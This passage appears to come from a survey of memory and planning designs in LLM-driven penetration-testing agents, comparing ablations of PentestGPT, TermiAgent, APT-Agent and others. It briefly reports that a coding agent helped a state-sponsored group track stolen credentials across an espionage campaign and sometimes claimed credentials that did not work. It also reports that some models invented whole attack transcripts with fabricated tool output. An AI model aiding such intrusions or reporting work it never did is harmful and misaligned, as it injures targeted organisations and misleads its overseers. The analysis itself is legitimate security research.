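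Searching records by meaning works badly for penetration tests. Deng and colleagues (2023) found that many tool outputs differ only in small details, which confused the retrieval. Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025), who present the testing agent TermiAgent in *Shell or Nothing*, add that network addresses, ports and commands carry little meaning for such a search to match. Neither team measured how often the search went wrong, but their account fits Chroma's finding that similar lines make the right one harder to pick out.

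Designers have mostly used other rules, and each rule misses different findings.

| Design | What goes into the record | Who writes it | What the model reads back | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT's task tree | Tasks, their status and short results | The model | The whole tree, when planning | Details the model left out |
| TermiAgent's memory tree | Commands, outputs and progress on each service | A memory module | The path from the current task to the root | Findings on other branches |
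| APT-Agent's logs | Each command and whether it worked | The harness, using a model's verdict | The log of the current stage | What the command's output revealed |
| Notes files | Whatever the model considers worth noting | The model | Whatever the model chooses to open | Notes it never reopens |
| PentestGPT v2's database | Hosts, services, credentials, sessions, vulnerabilities | The harness, from parsed tool output | Entries linked to the current task | Entries with no such link |
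| Newer autonomous PentestGPT | All findings, in an SQLite database | The agent software | A few recent items | Older findings |

### Showing the planner the whole record

The original PentestGPT keeps its record as a task tree. Deng and colleagues define the tree as a pair (*N*, *A*), where *N* is a set of nodes, each with exactly one parent except the root, and *A* gives each node its attributes, such as a status. In practice, the tree is an indented list in plain language. One of their examples marks the port scan as completed and lists three open ports below it. It also marks an anonymous login to the file server as a success, password guessing on the remote login as failed, and the search for a hidden administration page as still to do.

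After each command, PentestGPT updates the tree in four steps.

1. The model reads the latest result and rewrites the tree.
2. PentestGPT checks that only leaf nodes, the tasks with nothing below them, have changed. If anything higher up differs, the model has to correct the tree.
3. The model picks out the open tasks and chooses the most promising one.
4. A fresh session turns that task into commands. This session doesn't see the earlier conversation.

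Deng and colleagues added the check because a model that rewrites a long list may invent or alter entries. The check assumes that a single command should affect only the lowest-level task. It protects the overall structure well but can't detect a leaf that is wrong or incomplete.

In the running example, the model reads the settings file at step 20 and updates the leaf for that task. "Settings file read, database credentials found" would pass the check with or without the actual password. If the model leaves the password out, the password is lost at once, but if it's included, the model has to copy it correctly each time it rewrites the tree.

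At step 220 the model reads the whole tree, including the password. Each node has only one parent, so the tree doesn't link the settings file on host A to the login on host B, and the model has to make that connection itself. It must then include the password in the task it passes on, because the fresh session that writes the command can't look it up.

Models sometimes make such connections. On the VulnHub machine Hackable II, the attacker has to combine a file server that accepts uploads with a web server that displays the same files. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 on its own found the upload weakness but never linked it to the web server. PentestGPT moved between the two services, noticed that their files were identical and gained a command line. This is one machine, and the two systems also used different prompts, but a visible list of all open tasks should make such successes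 more likely.

PentestGPT's tree records failures poorly, since an entry such as "password guessing: failed" leaves out which passwords the agent tried. A human tester can repair such entries by editing the tree, and can also question a copy of it without changing the original.

In Mai and colleagues' tests, the design fared much worse without a person. An automated version gained control of none of 230 practice hosts. In over half the attempts, it issued scan commands that still contained a placeholder for the target's address, which a human typist would have filled in. The placeholders may have remained because planning and command writing happen in separate sessions, though Mai and colleagues did not test this.

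The tree's size is another limit. ARTEMIS ran on a network of about 8,000 hosts. A tree with one 15-token line per host would take 120,000 tokens, and the model would have to reproduce it after every command.

### Showing one branch or one stage

TermiAgent also uses a tree, but the model reads only part of it. Each node stores what the agent did and saw at one decision point, such as the choice of a service or an exploit. When the agent begins a new stage, the current node gets a child, which receives the relevant context. Before the next decision, the harness collects the nodes on the path from the current node back to the root. An agent working on a database therefore doesn't see failed attempts on the web server.

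The harness also stores this history at three levels of detail. The most detailed level is the original output without control characters, such as the codes for coloured text. The middle level lists the commands and their outcomes, and the shortest describes only the progress of the test. The part of TermiAgent that plans the next goal receives the shortest level, while the part that writes commands receives more detail. The compression uses the agent's stated reason for running each command to decide what to keep. The compressed record of a scan meant to find software versions should therefore include the versions, even if the command doesn't mention them.

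Mai and colleagues justify reading a single path by describing the attack surfaces on a host as mutually independent. That is often true when the aim is to break into one machine, but it is false in the password example, where the agent is working on host B and the useful finding is on host A's branch. The path from host B's login to the root doesn't include the settings file unless the agent reached host B through host A. TermiAgent also lists all paths through the tree and marks the ones it has already tried. This list could remind the agent that it searched host A, but it might not contain the password.

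APT-Agent keeps a separate log for each stage. For every command in the exploitation stage and the later file-retrieval stage, it records the step number, the command and the word "success" or "fail". A model decides which word applies. The harness then pastes the current stage's log into the prompt that asks for the next command.

*APT-Agent* gives two reasons for keeping so little. Raw output overwhelmed the prompt with irrelevant text, and whole transcripts were costly. The agent keeps no log of reconnaissance, because in the paper's tests reconnaissance found the same services every time. This is safe on a practice machine that never changes, but it would be risky on a client's network, where hosts go offline and scans miss things.

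The log does its main job well, which is to stop an agent from repeating a failed command. It is nearly useless for recovering the password, because the entry for step 20 would show that the agent read the settings file successfully but not what the file contained. A later stage might not even have that entry, since each stage is given only its own entries.

Two of APT-Agent's failed runs also involved sessions. On the Telnet service, the agent had opened a remote session but couldn't attach to it. A log of commands and outcomes has no field for open sessions, although APT-Agent queries its attack software for a list of them. The paper attributes this to errors in retrieving the session, so a better log might not have helped.

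### Leaving the choice to the agent

Many general-purpose agents have a folder where the model can save notes. The model decides what to write and when to reread it. ARTEMIS's supervising model keeps its notes partly in this way.

Notes can hold anything, including details that a database with fixed fields often has no place for, such as the reason for dropping a path or the exact list of passwords that failed on a login. But the model has to choose well both when saving a note and when reading it later. For example, it has to save a password at step 20 that has no use yet, then open the file at step 220, when its remaining transcript may contain no sign that the file holds anything relevant.

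A harness can remove the second decision by adding the notes to every prompt. For a test of 234 steps, a notes file of 2,000 tokens would add about 470,000 tokens of reading, which is under 2% of the 27 million that the model reads when every call includes the whole transcript. The file has to stay short, however, so the agent must also delete old notes and could lose information that way.

Real attackers have also kept their findings in files. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. Throughout the campaign, Claude wrote structured text files that tracked discovered services, stolen credentials, extracted data and the progress of each attack. According to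 Anthropic, these files let the operators resume after interruptions and hand work to one another.

This shows that plain files can carry an engagement from one session to the next, at least with human operators involved. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude failed to use something in the files, but says that Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. If such claims entered the files, they would have passed to the next session as findings.

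### Databases of findings

PentestGPT v2 stores facts in a database, separate from the history of how the agent found them. Each entry has a timestamp and a link to the point in the agent's search where it was found. The harness fills the database mainly by parsing tool output, and the model doesn't have to copy the whole record, so a password recorded correctly stays correct.

The harness searches a tree of possible attacks. For each step, it builds a new prompt from the actions that led to the current node, a snapshot of the state there, database entries about the current host or service, and short summaries of neighbouring branches. Compression starts when the prompt reaches 40% of the context window. Once the prompt passes 70%, the harness removes older parts of the path but keeps the findings.

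The password from host A would move through this design as follows.

1. At step 20 the harness recognises the user name and password in the output and creates a credentials entry. If the parser doesn't recognise them, the database has nothing to retrieve.
2. The harness passes new credentials to untested attack ideas elsewhere in the tree that might need them, and reconsiders abandoned branches for the same reason. If the agent hasn't yet found host B, there is nothing there to update.
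3. Between steps 21 and 219, the harness compresses old text, and the entry stays in the database.
4. At step 220 the harness gathers material for host B. The credentials entry is linked to host A, so a search for entries about host B may not return it.
5. The password can still reach the prompt by other routes. If the agent reached host B through host A, then host A lies on the current path. If host A is a neighbouring branch, its summary should list the credentials found there.

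In Deng and colleagues' design, the agent can thus recover the password in several ways, any of which would be enough. The design is weakest when the agent finds a host late, on a distant branch. Showing the agent every known credential whenever it faces a login would be a simple safeguard. Fifty credentials at 30 tokens each take 1,500 tokens, less than 1% of a 200,000-token context window.

Failed attempts are preserved less reliably than credentials, and the database has no entry type for them. The search tree records each executed step with its outcome, along with a success rate for each branch, which the planner can use to identify a branch that is going badly. But once the agent leaves a branch, other branches have access only to a summary of its status, findings, difficulty score and recommended next actions. This summary would not necessarily show that three particular passwords had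 already failed on a login.

A database also preserves false findings. Deng and colleagues warn that decoy systems can corrupt the agent's picture of the network, and that their evidence checks offer little protection against a convincing fake. A planted password could spread through the tree the same way a real one does. They also say the memory system doesn't provide continuity across separate sessions, so a week-long test would need something else, such as the files in the GTG-1002 campaign.

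The newer autonomous PentestGPT selects findings by recency instead. It stores all of them in SQLite, a database kept in a single file, but gives its planner only a few recent ones. If the planner received the ten latest findings and the agent recorded one every five steps, the planner would stop receiving the password from step 20 at about step 70. These numbers are invented, but any limit based on recency would have a similar effect.

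For the planner, this is nearly the same as a sliding window over the transcript. But the password is still in the file at step 220, so developers can fix the problem by changing one query, without enlarging the context window.

### Controller convergence

PentestGPT's maintainers call it "controller convergence" when the controller, the part of the agent that chooses the next task, keeps remapping surfaces it has already examined. A surface is anything open to attack, such as a service or a group of web pages.

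Giving the planner only a short list of recent findings could cause the agent to repeat work. Suppose the agent maps a web server's pages early in the test, then spends an hour on a file server. The web server's findings drop off the list. The planner's input now shows a host with a web server and no sign that anyone has explored it, so the planner may assign the mapping again. The new results push the file server's findings off the list. The agent could then alternate between the two servers for a long time, even though every finding is stored in the database.

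The repetition could also have nothing to do with memory. A planner that has run out of good ideas may fall back on mapping because mapping always produces some output, and an operator would see the same commands in both cases. In the three Enigma runs that Lovelace and colleagues examined, the agent had a new reason for each of its many returns, so repetition alone is not proof of memory loss.

Adding a list of covered surfaces to the planner's prompt could prevent repeated tests, provided the list also shows what information the agent had when it tested each one. If the list marked a login page only as done, the agent might skip it even after finding new credentials, and so miss a possible attack.

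### What memory added in PentestGPT v2

An ablation can test whether any of this improves results. Deng and colleagues started from a basic, sliding-window version of their 2026 agent and added one component at a time. All versions ran on GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

| Version | XBOW web tasks solved | Practice machines fully controlled (of 13) | GOAD hosts captured (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
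| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Adding tools and documentation | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Adding the search planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Adding memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Memory improved all three results. Deng and colleagues attribute the compromise of the fourth GOAD host to credentials that the agent could keep over a long attack. Memory should help there, since GOAD is the only one of the three test sets where a password from one host opens another.

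The separate effect of memory is unknown because memory was always added last, and Deng and colleagues didn't report a version with memory and no planner. The planner uses measurements of how full the context is, and the memory system makes those measurements more accurate, so some of the gain in the last row may come from better planning. If memory had been added first, its gain might have looked much larger or close to zero.

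The gains on machines and hosts are also small in absolute terms. Deng and colleagues report that results on the 13 machines vary by about one machine between trials, which is as large as the gain from memory. On GOAD, the full agent captured the same four hosts in all three trials, so its result is stable, but one extra host is weak evidence for a general claim about company networks.

The gain on the web tasks is more convincing statistically, at eight points against a typical variation of two or three. It is also puzzling, because the web tasks are short and there should be little to forget. One explanation is that the memory system also gives the model shorter, better-organised prompts. If so, part of its benefit does not come from remembering findings from hours ago.

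Memory was also not enough to compromise the fifth host on GOAD. The agent identified the attack it needed but couldn't carry it out within its token budget. As far as Deng and colleagues report, it had not forgotten anything relevant.

### Separating memory from the other components

APT-Agent offers a cleaner comparison. Besides its logs, it has a module that corrects the names of attack tools when the model invents them. *APT-Agent* reports results with both components, with each one alone, and with neither. Each setup had 70 runs on GPT-4o, with ten attempts on each of seven services on one practice machine, Metasploitable 2.

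| | Without name correction | With name correction |
|---|---|---|
| Without logs | 38 of 70 (54%) | 46 of 70 (66%) |
| With logs | 50 of 70 (71%) | 59 of 70 (84%) |

The logs added 12 successes without name correction and 13 with it, so their benefit barely depended on name correction. The PentestGPT v2 ablation can't isolate the effect of the logs in this way. If the runs are independent, the difference between 66% and 84% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true gain could be small but is probably above zero.

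The paper also compared the logs with three other ways of giving the model its history, counting the agent's duplicate commands over five attempts with each.

| What the model received | Duplicate commands | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Only the interpreted results | 49% | 2 of 5 |
| A summary, condensed repeatedly | 69% | 1 of 5 |
| Logs of commands and outcomes | 17% | 5 of 5 |

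These numbers measure repetition directly. The agent with the full conversation supposedly had its whole history, yet it still repeated two commands in five. A missing record can't explain that, and the agent more likely overlooked parts of its context window. The agent with the repeatedly condensed summary did worst, which agrees with the idea that summaries lose details such as the exact command that failed.

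However, five runs per method are too few to rank the first two. The main advantage of the logs may be that they list each failure explicitly, whereas with a full conversation the model has to infer the same failures from pages of output.

The paper reports that on UnrealIRCd, a chat service, the logs cut the average number of steps needed to retrieve files from 52 to 3. However, the paper limited each stage to 30 steps, so an average of 52 is impossible unless the limit did not apply in that test.

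When a service required password guessing, the password was in a short word list, and the agent attacked one machine throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a list of failed commands reduces repetition, but not that it would help an agent connect findings across hosts. The design of the log suggests that it would not.

### Same record, different selection

In the TermiAgent ablation, Mai and colleagues changed only what the model read. One version of the harness gave it the path from the current node of the memory tree to the root, and the other put the entire tree in the prompt. Both versions had the same findings on record, so the comparison isolates the effect of selecting which findings the model sees better than the other experiments do.

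The test used Qwen3-30B, an open model, on 230 hosts. Each host had one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. The agent had five attempts at each host and succeeded if any attempt gave it a command line. With selective reading, TermiAgent succeeded on 118 hosts. When it read the whole tree instead, it failed on 79 of those, a loss of 67%. Removing its collection of ready-to-use exploits reduced the total less, from 118 to 83.

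This is the largest effect of any memory ablation described here, and it came from hiding information. It suggests that a harness can seriously hurt performance by showing the complete record, at least with a model of this size. Mai and colleagues didn't repeat the ablation with a stronger model, but one that handles long prompts better would probably lose less.

Without selective reading, TermiAgent lost nearly 20 of the 36 eight-service hosts it had compromised with it, or roughly 55%, compared with about 72% of the hosts with fewer services. This weakens the paper's argument that selective reading matters most on complex targets, which relies on eight-service hosts being the largest group lost. Long records of failed attempts on a single service may add more clutter than a large number of services does.

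Selective reading may also save money. On 18 hosts that both TermiAgent and a rival agent, VulnBot, captured, TermiAgent's cheapest successful attempt cost less than a cent on average, compared with about ten cents for VulnBot's. Mai and colleagues credit shorter prompts and a better order of attack, but some of the saving may come from cheaper models, because the comparison counted each agent's successes with any of several models.

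The benchmark stops once the agent controls a host and includes no movement between machines, so it never tests whether the agent can retrieve a finding from a different branch. TermiAgent's rule looks excellent here partly because these tasks rarely require the information it hides. On a company network, the same rule could hide a password the agent needs.

### Other comparisons

The 2023 study by Deng and colleagues also included an ablation. Without the module that maintains the task tree, PentestGPT completed only 53.6% of the sub-tasks that the full system completed. The reduced system also did worse than plain GPT-4, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the remaining modules producing long, mismatched text that confused the model. The loss of the tree alone therefore probably accounts for less than the full 46.4% shortfall.

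The full PentestGPT system completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. That gain includes the effects of separate planning and command sessions and of better prompts. Removing the module that shortens tool output caused only a slight drop in performance. Deng and colleagues think the drop was small partly because the tree retains the context of the test.

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) compared three single models with three modular systems on tasks ranging from network scans to attacks on Windows domains. Systems most often repeated commands they had already completed when their memory was fragmented or their modules did not pass on results. One system, PenHeal, did this less, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its persistent plan and to prompts to consider alternatives.

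PenHeal also needed less human help, with 5 interventions across the seven task categories, compared with 34 for PentestGPT and 49 for another system, AutoAttacker. Interventions can hide context loss, because a person may remind the agent of a result it has forgotten. But PenHeal also retrieves documentation and has a separate module that guides its commands, so the difference can't be attributed to its memory alone.

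Huang and colleagues then tried five additions to the systems, including a shared record called Global Context Memory, which is meant to keep context coherent. The other four improve messaging between modules, tool choice, planning, and reactions to live events. The researchers conclude that such additions significantly improve modular agents, especially on complex tasks with many steps. Because this conclusion covers all five additions, it is weak evidence that memory alone helps.

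The April 2026 survey by Peng and colleagues is the broadest comparison, and it also included two ordinary coding agents. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs, and they report that poor memory management made several multi-agent systems worse. They argue that success on long tasks depends on whether an agent records critical state correctly, retains it, and uses it in later decisions.

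One XBOW challenge required the agent to combine several weaknesses. Only 17% of attempts completed the chain, and the rest either missed a weakness or failed to combine the ones they had found. Peng and colleagues conclude that explicit memory structures help preserve critical information in such cases. This is plausible, but they compared whole systems that differ in many other respects. An agent could also fail to combine weaknesses because it planned badly, even with every finding in its context.

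With only minimal instructions, the two coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69, ahead of most of the specialised systems. This complicates the case for elaborate records, because a competent general harness may already manage its context well enough on short web tasks, and a poorly designed memory component can do more harm than good.

Peng and colleagues also tested databases of general attack knowledge, such as descriptions of known exploits. Removing the database improved the scores of three of the six agents, from 42 to 57 in one case and from 83 to 90 in another. According to the logs, the databases often returned text that didn't match the target, which led the agents towards the wrong attack. Engagement state should be more relevant, because it consists of the agent's own findings rather than published knowledge. But a harness that shows an old password for the wrong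 account, or a closed session as though it were open, could mislead an agent in the same way.

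## Whether lost memory or weak planning stops the agent

An external record can get a stalled agent moving again only if the agent stalled because it lost an earlier finding. Researchers disagree about how often that happens.

The oldest explanation is that agents lose their findings. In 2023 Deng and colleagues concluded that chat models couldn't remember enough to link weaknesses in different services into one attack, so they designed PentestGPT's task tree to fix this. In their 2026 paper on PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues argue that the root cause is instead that agents can't judge how hard a path is. An agent that can't tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30 will stay on a bad one, and its failed attempts fill the context window until it stops using earlier findings. In September 2026 Lovelace and colleagues suggested in *Big Enough to Break Out* that agents often have the evidence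 for a way forward but never form a concrete plan from it.

Lost memory and weak planning can both contribute to the same failure. Suppose the agent reads the password on host A at step 20, then spends steps 60 to 200 on a hopeless login elsewhere, and the harness drops the password from the prompt. A record of credentials would prevent this failure, but so would a planner that gave up on the login after ten tries. Neither would help an agent that has the password in its prompt at host B and doesn't try it there.

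Experiments often change several things at once, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, points out that the number of steps in a task, the size of the context window and the persistence of information can vary independently. A harness can run a long task with a small window by summarising, while a system with a huge window may keep nothing between sessions.

### A record of explored surfaces

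Lovelace and colleagues tested the first explanation by giving two versions of PentestGPT a record of the surfaces they had already explored. The legacy version, which ran on Kimi K2.5 on university computers, uses the task tree and has a person type in whatever the model proposes. The autonomous version ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One model, the Supervisor, chooses a task, and another, the Executor, carries it out. Ordinary code then checks the result and stores it in the SQLite database.

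Every call in the autonomous version starts a fresh session, so the Supervisor has only what the harness selects for it. This selection includes the open tasks, the four most recently closed ones, six recent observations and any older observations that a task depends on. The new record was meant to let the Supervisor recover information no longer included. Code copied each observation into text files, which the Supervisor could check before ordering more mapping.

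In the legacy version, the harness placed a summary of confirmed findings and dead ends in front of each new tool output. An extra model call then updated the summary in every cycle. The summary started empty in each trial, so the agent couldn't learn from earlier attempts.

The targets were Metasploitable 2, Bob and Tr0ll, all public practice machines. For Bob and Tr0ll, the researchers wrote a checklist of 14 steps from at least two published solutions before reading the transcripts. They credited a step only when a transcript contained direct evidence of it.

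| System and machine | Record | Trials solved | Average planning steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy, Metasploitable 2 | No | 5 of 5 | 2.4 | – |
| Legacy, Metasploitable 2 | Yes | 5 of 5 | 2.4 | – |
| Legacy, Bob | No | 0 of 1 | 32.0 | – |
| Legacy, Tr0ll | No | 0 of 2 | 24.5 | – |
| Autonomous, Metasploitable 2 | No | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | $0.82 |
| Autonomous, Metasploitable 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 | 3.0 | $0.79 |
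| Autonomous, Bob | No | 3 of 3 | 9.3 | $5.99 |
| Autonomous, Bob | Yes | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | $5.98 |
| Autonomous, Tr0ll | No | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | $3.60 |
| Autonomous, Tr0ll | Yes | 3 of 3 | 6.3 | $3.04 |

A planning step is one reasoning cycle in the legacy system and one Supervisor decision in the autonomous system, so the two systems' step counts aren't comparable.

The record improved neither system's success rate, but it couldn't have, because the researchers tested it only on machines that the system already solved in every trial without it. The legacy system did fail on Bob, where it completed 7 of the 14 steps, and on Tr0ll, where it completed 9 in one trial and 7 in the other. The researchers never ran it with the record on those machines because they had moved on to the autonomous version. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether memory would have helped in the one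 legacy trial where the reviewers saw context loss.

The drawbacks are clearer. On Metasploitable 2, the record nearly tripled the legacy system's reasoning time per cycle, from 99.3 to 286.6 seconds, and every trial with the record was slower than every trial without it. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra model call that writes the summary, so it comes from this design and not from memory in general. The autonomous version used code to write its record and avoided that delay, though the Supervisor wrote about 18% more text per decision on the same machine.

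Looking things up can also distract an agent. In an early version, the Executor could consult the record too. During one attempt to escalate privileges, it spent so many of its limited turns on lookups that it stopped one step short of full control. The researchers then let only the Supervisor consult the record, which it did in 16 of its 27 decisions on Bob.

On Tr0ll, the agent made 30% fewer decisions with the record than without it. Lovelace and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the record, because the agent repeated no mapping work in either condition and costs vary widely between runs. Without the record, one Bob trial cost $1.84 and another $10.28. Their caution is reasonable with three trials per condition. However, a record might also help a planner combine old findings, and a count of repeated work wouldn't detect that benefit.

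### Whether anything was missing

Lovelace and colleagues report that the retrieval failure the record was meant to fix never occurred in the autonomous trials. Their script found no repeated task with the same objective on any of the three machines, and at most four returns to a surface per trial, each after new evidence. They conclude that no finding left the planner's view.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the count. Only six recent observations are guaranteed a place in the Supervisor's prompt, so an early one could drop out without causing a repeat, because the agent might not need it again. Saved copies of each prompt would show whether this happened. Even so, these runs were too short and too successful to test whether a record prevents retrieval failure.

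The main evidence for weak planning comes from the three stalled legacy trials. On Bob, the agent gained a command line through a web page and noticed some commands that might give it higher privileges. It then spent about six cycles trying variations of that idea and never found the credentials that lead to full control. Both Tr0ll trials went wrong when the agent misread a finding, in one case after repeating its own earlier work.

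Lovelace and colleagues write that each of these transcripts contained findings relevant to a way forward that the agent failed to connect or act on. But the legacy harness trimmed the conversation to about forty messages, or about twenty cycles if each cycle adds two messages, and the Bob trial ran for 32 cycles. A reviewer with the complete log could therefore find evidence that the model no longer received, unless the task tree still included it. The misread file name on Tr0ll is a better example of the agent failing despite having the evidence, since it had just found the file.

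The autonomous system stalled only on a longer target, the Hack The Box machine Enigma. The researchers ran it three times on Enigma with Claude Opus 5, a limit of 60 decisions and the record switched off. None of the runs gained a foothold. Each run had 56 to 59 tasks, including 24 to 26 enumeration tasks and 27 to 32 tests of possible weaknesses. Two of the final logs contain no exploitation tasks, and the third contains four that failed. One run crashed, and restoring it erased an exploitation task that the Supervisor had chosen, so the logs slightly understate how often the system tried to attack.

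PentestGPT's maintainers saw the same pattern in their own Enigma run and called it over-decomposition, meaning that the planner keeps splitting a surface into smaller things to examine and never commits to an attack. No task repeated an earlier objective, which fits that description.

It also fits a subtler retrieval failure. After fifty tasks, most early observations were probably outside the Supervisor's prompt. A planner that never has two findings in its prompt at once will struggle to combine them, and may keep inventing new tests without repeating any. Lovelace and colleagues propose running Enigma again with the record on, which would be far more informative than the runs on the short machines.

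All of these results come from one to five trials per condition, each on a single host, so no agent ever had to use a password from one host on another. The baseline already stored its state in a database, so the experiment could test only an additional way of reading it. The two systems also differ in model, harness, autonomy and memory, so it is impossible to say why the newer one did better.

Another problem is that solutions to these machines are public. Peng and colleagues describe models that write out a whole attack, including invented tool outputs, without interacting with the target. This happened in 38.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs on an older set of challenges, and 14.1% leaked a solution. Lovelace and colleagues required real output as evidence, which rules out invented attacks but not remembered ones. They call for a new target with no published solution.

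### Estimating how hard a path is

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2 around a number called the Task Difficulty Index, which the harness calculates for each branch of the search:

TDI = 0.3 *H* + 0.3 (1 − *E*) + 0.2 *C* + 0.2 (1 − *S*)

- *H* is the model's guess of how many steps remain, scaled from 0 to 1 across the open branches.
- *E* is the average strength of the evidence along the path, from 0.3 for a service the agent has merely identified to 1.0 for a working login.
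- *C* is the share of the context window in use.
- *S* is the success rate of earlier attempts on the branch, smoothed so that a few results don't push it to 0 or 1.

In 50 trial runs, the model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, but they ranked the paths fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71), so the formula uses only their relative values. The agent attacks when the index is below 0.3 and gathers more information when it is above 0.6. In between, the model chooses which to do. If the index exceeds 0.8 after about three attempts, the harness drops the branch.

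Suppose the agent is guessing passwords on host B, with *H* = 0.5, *E* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.2. Before any attempts, *S* is 0.5 under the usual smoothing rule, and the index is 0.44. After 47 failures, *S* falls to about 0.02, but the index rises only to 0.54, because failures alone can add at most 0.1.

A second score does more to move the agent away. To choose its next branch, the planner calculates

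promise + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*) − 0.5 · TDI

where *N* is the number of actions so far and *n* the number spent on that branch. Promise estimates the chance of success and falls after each failure, from 0.8 to 0.34 after three. Suppose the agent has taken 50 actions, 47 on guessing passwords and 3 on another service. Password guessing then scores about 0.24. The other service, with a promise of 0.3 and an index of 0.6, scores about 1.6, so the planner switches. Most of that gap comes from the number of attempts, and the agent would have switched even without the difficulty term.

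The difficulty penalty alone has a modest effect. Deng and colleagues compared settings on 30 traces from Hack The Box machines, using GPT-4o. The agent completed 68.4% of sub-tasks without the penalty and 73.8% with it, while the share of steps that went back to another branch rose from 12% to 34%. They chose the strength of the penalty on those same traces, so the result probably overstates the benefit.

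The introduction to their paper makes a much larger claim, that adding difficulty assessment cut Type B failures, the ones due to state and planning, from 58% to 27% while Type A failures stayed the same. The paper gives no table or description of the experiment behind this figure. The two types made up all the original failures, so the percentages make sense only as shares of a fixed set of runs. If that set was the same 200 runs, about 62 would have succeeded the second time.

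Even taken at face value, the drop doesn't show how much difficulty assessment improved memory and how much it improved planning. Forgetting accounted for 18 of the 58 points and the other three categories for 40. Those three must have fallen to 9 points if difficulty assessment did nothing about forgetting, but only to 27 if it eliminated forgetting. Difficulty assessment seems likely to have had some effect on memory, because the harness uses the context load to decide when to compress the transcript.

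On the 13 practice machines, the complete PentestGPT v2 explored 7.8 branches per machine, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT. It changed direction after an average of 5.1 steps instead of 12.4, and made 2.6 successful changes of direction per machine instead of 0.4. But v2 also has better tools and a better memory, so its planner may not explain all of the difference. In the ablation, the planner and the memory each added one captured host on GOAD, so they look about equally useful on the task where both should matter most.

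Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) raise a further objection in *Baselines Before Architecture*. They ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which has no attack planner or persistent memory for security work, on the 104 XBOW web tasks with GPT-5.2. It solved 84 tasks in one pass and 82 in the other, an average of 79.8%. They compared this with PentestGPT v2's published 85%. That figure appears to be the best of three trials that averaged 83%, so the gap between the averages is probably closer to three points than five.

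The basic agent in PentestGPT v2's ablation solved only 54% of the same tasks, so much of the gain attributed to tools, planning and memory may come from a weak starting point. The comparison is loose because Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the targets and set their own spending limit. It also provides little evidence about long tests, where they expect structured memory to be more useful for tracking credentials and privilege changes.

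Difficulty estimates can also mislead an agent. PlayerTwo, the only one of the 13 machines that PentestGPT v2 never solved, requires attacking a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service and tried three times to find a flaw before the harness dropped the branch. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty index can't distinguish a hard path from a new one.

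By the published formula, the branch should have survived three failures unless the context window was about two-thirds full, because the terms other than context load add up to at most 0.67 and the index must pass 0.8 for the branch to be dropped. Either the window was that full or the software departs from the formula. If the window was the reason, a memory problem helped cause what looks like a planning decision.

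### Forgetting and fixation on Falafel

Nearly every explanation fits the original PentestGPT's 47 failed cracking attempts on Falafel. The agent never went back to the administrator's hash, whose format pointed to a flaw in the login check. Deng and colleagues blame degraded context, and the output of dozens of cracking attempts could have pushed the original database listing out of the agent's context.

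Fixation explains the run as well as forgetting does. A cracking command has to include the hash or name a file that contains it. If the model typed out the hash each time, the clue stayed in its recent transcript, so forgetting can't be why it missed the flaw. If the commands named only a file, the hash might not have appeared in the transcript since the early steps. The paper doesn't describe the commands, but the log would show which kind the model used.

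The model may also have failed to recognise the flaw. PentestGPT v2 solved Falafel. It looked for other ways in after its difficulty index rose, and it found the right one when its knowledge base returned documentation on that kind of hash. Its memory then kept the credentials it needed for the later stages. The new agent differed from the old one in judgement, knowledge and memory, so its success doesn't show which of these the old one lacked.

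Agents outside security get stuck in similar ways. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, describes "in-context locking", in which an agent holds on to its early assumptions and tries only a few familiar actions. As GLM-4.5's transcripts grew longer, the entropy of its output fell, meaning its choices became more predictable. Some narrowing is natural as an agent learns a task, but if a long history itself causes fixation, giving the agent more of its history could make it worse.

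*UltraHorizon* traces other failures to gaps in ability, including poor memory management. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) likewise finds that planning errors and forgetting were both dominant problems in more than 3,100 agent runs across several fields. Early mistakes in dividing up a task carried through to later steps, and fuller contexts made agents forget more. A model classified the failures, and the researchers checked its judgements against human ones.

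Planning and memory can partly compensate for each other, although *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* holds that each addresses a failure the other can't compensate for. A planner that drops bad paths early leaves more room in the context window for old findings, and a good record of failed attempts can stop a poor planner from trying them again.

### A test that would separate the explanations

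The most direct test is to give a stalled agent the fact it seems to have lost and see whether it proceeds. No one appears to have published such an experiment for penetration tests. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they repeated a lost instruction to their email agent.

For a penetration test, the experiment could run as follows.

1. Take a stalled run and search its full log for a finding that the agent recorded earlier and now needs. Check whether the finding was in the text the model received when it stalled.
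2. Restore the target machine and the agent's state to that step. The autonomous PentestGPT suits this well, because its state is in a database and every call starts afresh. Lovelace and colleagues already resumed their Enigma runs from that database.
3. Start several groups of copies from the same point, and add a different piece of text to each group.
4. Count how many copies reach the next stage of the attack within, say, 20 steps.

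| Text added to the copies | What it suggests if more copies then proceed |
|---|---|
| True but irrelevant findings | Any interruption, or chance, can free the agent |
| All findings of the missing kind, such as every recorded credential | The agent had lost a finding |
| An instruction to leave the current path, with no new facts | The agent had misjudged the path |
| The link itself, such as "try host A's password on host B" | The agent had the evidence but no plan |

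The copies with irrelevant findings are the baseline for the others. If no group proceeds, the agent probably lacks a skill or some knowledge, as on PlayerTwo.

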